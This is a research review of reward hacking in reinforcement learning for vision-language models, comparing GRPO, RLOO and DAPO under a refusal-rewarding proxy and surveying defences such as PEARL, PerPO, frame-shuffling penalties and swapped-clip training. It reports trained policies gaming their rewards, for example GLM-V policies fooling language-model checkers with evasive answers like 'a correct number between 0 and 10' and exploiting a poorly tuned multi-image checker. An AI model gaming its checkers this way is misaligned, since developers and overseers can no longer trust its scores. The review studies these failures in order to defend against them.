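Yao and colleagues compared training algorithms using a reward that is almost entirely wrong. It gives 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, whatever the question. They trained models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 questions and tested them on 500 more.

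RLOO compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. DAPO differs from GRPO in how it limits the size of updates, among other changes.

The hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO. With DAPO it fell as model size increased, from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion. RLOO did the most damage on harmless questions, where 86.1% of the largest model's answers scored lower than before training.

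Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's result to dividing by the standard deviation, which shrinks extreme rewards. If one of eight responses contains the exact sentence and the other seven get −1, RLOO gives the first response an advantage of 6, while GRPO gives it about 2.6. But DAPO normally divides by the standard deviation too, so their explanation doesn't account for why DAPO did as badly as RLOO at 2 billion parameters.

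At 2 billion parameters, GRPO's reward also rose more slowly than the other two algorithms' rewards. Its apparent robustness may be partly due to this slower learning, which would also delay progress on a good reward. It would be fairer to compare the algorithms at the same proxy reward or the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The ranking may also not hold for other tasks. In Long and colleagues' captioning runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, DAPO did clearly worse than GRPO.

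### What carries over to human preferences

None of Yao and colleagues' rewards came from human preferences, but they argue that the same mismatch arises with human feedback whenever the reward is imperfect. The imperfections differ, however. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that a reward model trained on preferences learns to reward features that annotators tended to approve of, such as an authoritative tone, whereas a check of the final answer ignores how the policy reached it.

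A reference answer probably helps in RLHF too, since the reward model in Fact-RLHF is given similar text. Rewarding refusals is also a danger in RLHF if annotators prefer a refusal whenever they are unsure. The hacking rates do not carry over, because they depend on the point values that Yao and colleagues chose. Their formulas also make it possible to calculate in advance when refusing earns a higher reward than answering. With a learned reward, a developer has to estimate this from sampled answers, as in Luo and colleagues' check before training.

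### Policies that fooled their answer checkers

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a technical report by the GLM-V Team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, documents two examples of reward hacking. In pilot experiments of more than 500 training steps, a policy answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a question about speed in relativity with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some of the language models acting as reward models gave these replies high scores.

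The GLM-V Team also found that one bad checker can harm unrelated skills. In one run, the checker for science and mathematics was carefully tuned, but the checkers for other single-image and multi-image questions were not. The policy learned to fool the multi-image checker. After about step 150, the science and mathematics reward stopped growing, and scores fell sharply on MMMU, MathVista and AI2D, three benchmarks in those subjects. The team blames the multi-image checker for the collapse, which is credible, but the single-image checker was also faulty in that run, and the report doesn't describe an otherwise identical run with both checkers fixed.

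Their remedies include:

- having the policy enclose its final answer in special markers and checking only the enclosed text
- turning multiple-choice questions into questions with a blank to fill in, so that guessing pays less
- using different rules for different tasks, so that "43" and "43.0" match in mathematics but not when the task is to copy text from an image
- testing each checker on the kinds of answers that policies produce for its task

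The markers alone would not help with the counting question, because the policy could put the evasive phrase inside them. An exact comparison of numbers would reject that phrase. The relativity question is harder to secure, since the final system still uses a language model to judge physics answers with units. A developer could add both evasive replies to the checker's tests. The report does not measure how much each remedy contributed.

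### Perceptual checks as a gate

*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's errors on WeMath, a visual mathematics test, before and after GRPO with a reward based on the final answer. Reasoning errors fell substantially, but errors in reading the diagram hardly changed. The paper's method, PEARL, adds a checklist of simple questions about the visual facts each problem requires, such as the size of a labelled angle. GPT-4.1 writes the checklist in advance from the problem and its answer.

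A training step works as follows:

1. The policy answers the whole checklist five times, and a program computes the share of correct answers, P.
2. If P is zero, PEARL skips the main problem.
3. Otherwise, the policy answers the main problem five times, and PEARL multiplies the resulting GRPO advantages by P or 0.5, whichever is smaller.
4. The checklist answers also earn a reward of their own, with a weight of 0.1 in the training objective.

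Yao and colleagues cite PEARL as an example of a hard gate, but the gate is lenient. With a checklist of four questions, it closes only if all 20 answers are wrong. A single correct answer opens it, though with a multiplier of only 0.05 on the main problem. The multiplier is also the same for all five answers to the main problem, so a correct answer that cites an invented angle gets as much credit as one that cites the real angle. PEARL therefore reduces learning from images that the policy reads badly, but it doesn't detect which response fabricated its evidence.

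With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average accuracy over six reasoning benchmarks rose from 44.2% with GRPO to 47.9% with PEARL. The ablation adds the components in order:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.2 |
| + reward for checklist answers | 45.8 |
| + looser filtering of training examples, no KL penalty | 46.7 |
| + gate and multiplier | 47.9 |

The gate and multiplier account for 1.2 of the 3.7 points, less than the plain reward for checklist answers. In a separate comparison, setting that reward's weight to zero gave 44.8%, barely above GRPO. If the gate and multiplier stayed in place in that run, they added little without the checklist reward.

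A longer checklist based on a detailed description of the image did not help (45.5%), perhaps because many of its questions were irrelevant to the problem. On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO lowered average accuracy from 62.0% to 61.1%, while PEARL raised it to 63.5%. PEARL reduced reading errors on WeMath, but Zhang and colleagues report no hacking rate, so the results do not show how often a correct answer still relied on invented evidence.

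### Rewards that ignore the image

Preference training can raise the probability of preferred wording without making the policy use the image more. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this image-unconditional reward hacking in *PerPO*. To counter it, they train on tasks whose answers can be scored precisely against the image. For locating an object, the score is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the area they cover together. For copying text, it is based on the number of edits needed to correct the output.

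PerPO samples 20 answers per prompt and ranks them by this score. It then applies a version of DPO to every pair, giving more weight to pairs whose scores differ more. The policy trains on a fixed set of answers, so PerPO is preference optimisation rather than full reinforcement learning.

Training on 3,000 examples with PerPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy at locating objects on the RefCOCOg benchmark from 49.4% to 60.0%, compared with 55.9% for ordinary DPO. PerPO's advantage over DPO was larger with the image as input than without it, which Zhu and colleagues take as evidence that PerPO relies more on the image. However, any improvement at locating objects would produce some of this difference, because finding an object's box requires the image.

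The benefit for VQA was slight. Accuracy on VQAv2, a large general test, rose from 78.5% to 78.8%. On MMHal-Bench, the share of responses with hallucinations rose from 54% to 57%, though DPO raised it further, to 62%. Precise visual rewards evidently improve performance on the tasks they score, but there is little sign that they make a policy's other answers depend more on the image.

### The strength of a penalty in video question answering

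Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, penalises answers that do not depend on the video. During GRPO training, Qwen3-VL-8B answers each question once with the video's frames in order and once with the frames shuffled. If the first answer is correct and the second is the same, the reward falls by λ. For answers in the required format, the reward is:

| Answer to the original video | Answer after shuffling | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
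|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Same | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Correct | Different | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Same or different | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Xu measured the effect on 640 held-out multiple-choice questions about the order or progression of events. The figures are percentages of these questions, averaged over checkpoints late in training. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| λ | Answer unchanged by shuffling | Accuracy | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed |
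|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 82 | 78 | 4 |
| 1 | 67 | 61 | 47 | 14 |
| 2 | 48 | 55 | 38 | 17 |

A stronger penalty made answers more sensitive to the order of the frames, but accuracy fell by 27 points. Xu suggests that the shortcut had inflated the accuracy that was lost. The design of the reward may also explain the drop. With λ at 1 or 2, a wrong answer receives a higher reward than a correct one that stays the same when the frames are shuffled, so the policy benefits from giving up correct answers it could have reached from a single frame. It could also learn to recognise shuffled frames and switch to another option. That would improve its test result, because the penalty and the test use the same shuffling. Reversing the video or cutting out the decisive moment would be a more independent test.

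The policy may have been using the video even without the penalty. Shuffling leaves every frame intact, and a person can often guess the order of events from the frames.

Xu's timing results are useful despite these problems. Without the penalty, the share of unchanged answers stayed at 75% to 78% until about step 16, then rose to 91% within roughly a dozen steps. A second random seed gave nearly the same curve. Adding the penalty (λ = 1) for 50 steps before this rise lowered the share to 60%, while adding it for 50 steps afterwards left the share between 78% and 88%. This suggests checking for shortcuts within the first few dozen steps, though the timing comes from a single model and will differ in other set-ups.

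### Modality rewards in audio-visual models

Questions about sound allow a cleaner test because the image should not affect the answer. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, Ma and Lin (2026) studied models that take both images and audio. They chose pairs of clips for which the same question has different answers, and tested all four combinations of image and audio. Comparing these combinations shows how much the image and the audio each shift the model's preference between the two answers. The Shortcut Index is the image's share of the total effect, which should be zero here. Before any repair, it was close to one half for the models they tested.

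They tried six versions of GRPO, each for 1,000 steps. Four added a reward from a judge that scored the policy's description of what it saw and heard, or tested whether the description was enough to answer the question. None removed the shortcut:

- Three of the judge-based rewards increased the image's effect, though the index moved by no more than 0.02.
- The fourth was inconclusive, because Ma and Lin evaluated it on only 31 groups of questions.
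- Rewarding only the answer and its format left the index almost unchanged (+0.003).
- Adding clips with swapped audio or images to the training data lowered it by 0.021.

Although the reward gave visual and audio descriptions equal weight, one judge awarded points for visual descriptions about three times as often, so the policy earned more by describing the picture.

Supervised training on the swapped clips worked much better. Ma and Lin labelled every combination with the answer that fit the input the question asked about, so neither the image alone nor a mismatch between image and sound could predict the label for a question about sound. On test questions set aside until all the models were final, the index fell by 59.9%, from 0.559 to 0.224. When image and sound disagreed, the model's answers followed the sound 13.7 percentage points more often. The improvement lasted through 8,274 further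 steps of GRPO. Removing one input during training left the index about twice as high as swapping it did.

This fix changes the policy's training data instead of its reward. For ordinary VQA, a developer could pair photographs for which the same question has different answers. If each question has only one image, the conflict would have to come from text, such as a misleading caption in the prompt.

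### Soft bonuses and hard gates

A soft bonus adds points for visual evidence, whereas a hard gate withholds the reward for the answer unless the evidence passes. Let a be 1 for a correct answer and v be 1 for evidence that the checker accepts:

- bonus: reward = a + 0.5v
- gate: reward = a × v

The gate removes two easy ways to earn reward. A correct answer with rejected evidence earns 1 point under the bonus, and a wrong answer padded with accepted evidence earns 0.5 points, but both earn nothing under the gate. If the checker is easy to fool, though, a policy can still satisfy the gate with invented evidence and a guessed answer. Replacing Yao and colleagues' keyword bonus with a keyword gate would not fix this weakness.

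A gate can also reject so many responses that the model has nothing to learn from. Ma and Lin designed one that gave a reward only if swapping the relevant input reversed the model's preference and swapping the irrelevant one did not. They tried it on four responses to each of 179 prompts, and none passed, so they did not train with this reward. The models had written out their reasoning before answering, and their final answers depended far more on that text than on the image or audio.

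PEARL avoids this problem because its gate is lenient and the model can earn a reward on the checklist even when it earns none on the main question. A fully soft alternative, PAPO, from *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, adds a term to the training objective and needs no extra annotation or reward model. The paper reports 30.5% fewer perception errors. In PEARL's comparison, the better of two PAPO versions averaged 39.2% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 45.8% with a 7-billion-parameter model, against 39.8% and 47.9% for PEARL. These methods differ in more than the gate. Isolating the gate's effect would require testing the same checker once as a bonus and once as a gate, which none of these studies does.

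### Which defences have passed tests on held-out questions

Held-out questions are more likely to expose a shortcut when they come from different sources than the training data.

| Defence | Held-out questions | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-aware and evidence-aware rewards | 320 clear questions, or 512 including ambiguous ones, from the same four benchmarks | Hacking and answer quality, rated by a VLM judge |
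| PEARL | Six reasoning benchmarks | Accuracy, plus types of error on one benchmark |
| PerPO | VQAv2 and other general benchmarks | Accuracy and hallucination |
| Frame-shuffling penalty | 640 questions from outside the training distribution | Sensitivity to shuffling, and accuracy |
| Supervised training on swapped clips | 257 groups of questions from the same dataset, plus two other datasets | Influence of image and sound, and accuracy |

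Only the swapped-clip training improved both a direct measure of shortcut use and accuracy on outside data. On AVHBench, a hallucination benchmark not used in training, accuracy on questions about sounds rose by 5.8 percentage points, and by 11.3 after further GRPO. The answer-aware reward was tested with a direct measure of hacking, but not on another benchmark. PEARL has the broadest tests of accuracy. The frame-shuffling penalty made answers more sensitive to the video but greatly reduced accuracy.

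The GLM-V Team's models did well on many public benchmarks, but the team did not train matching models with and without the repaired checkers. Researchers have tested shortcut-aware reward models on held-out visual questions only by using them to choose from 64 sampled answers, so there is no VQA result for a policy trained against such a reward model.
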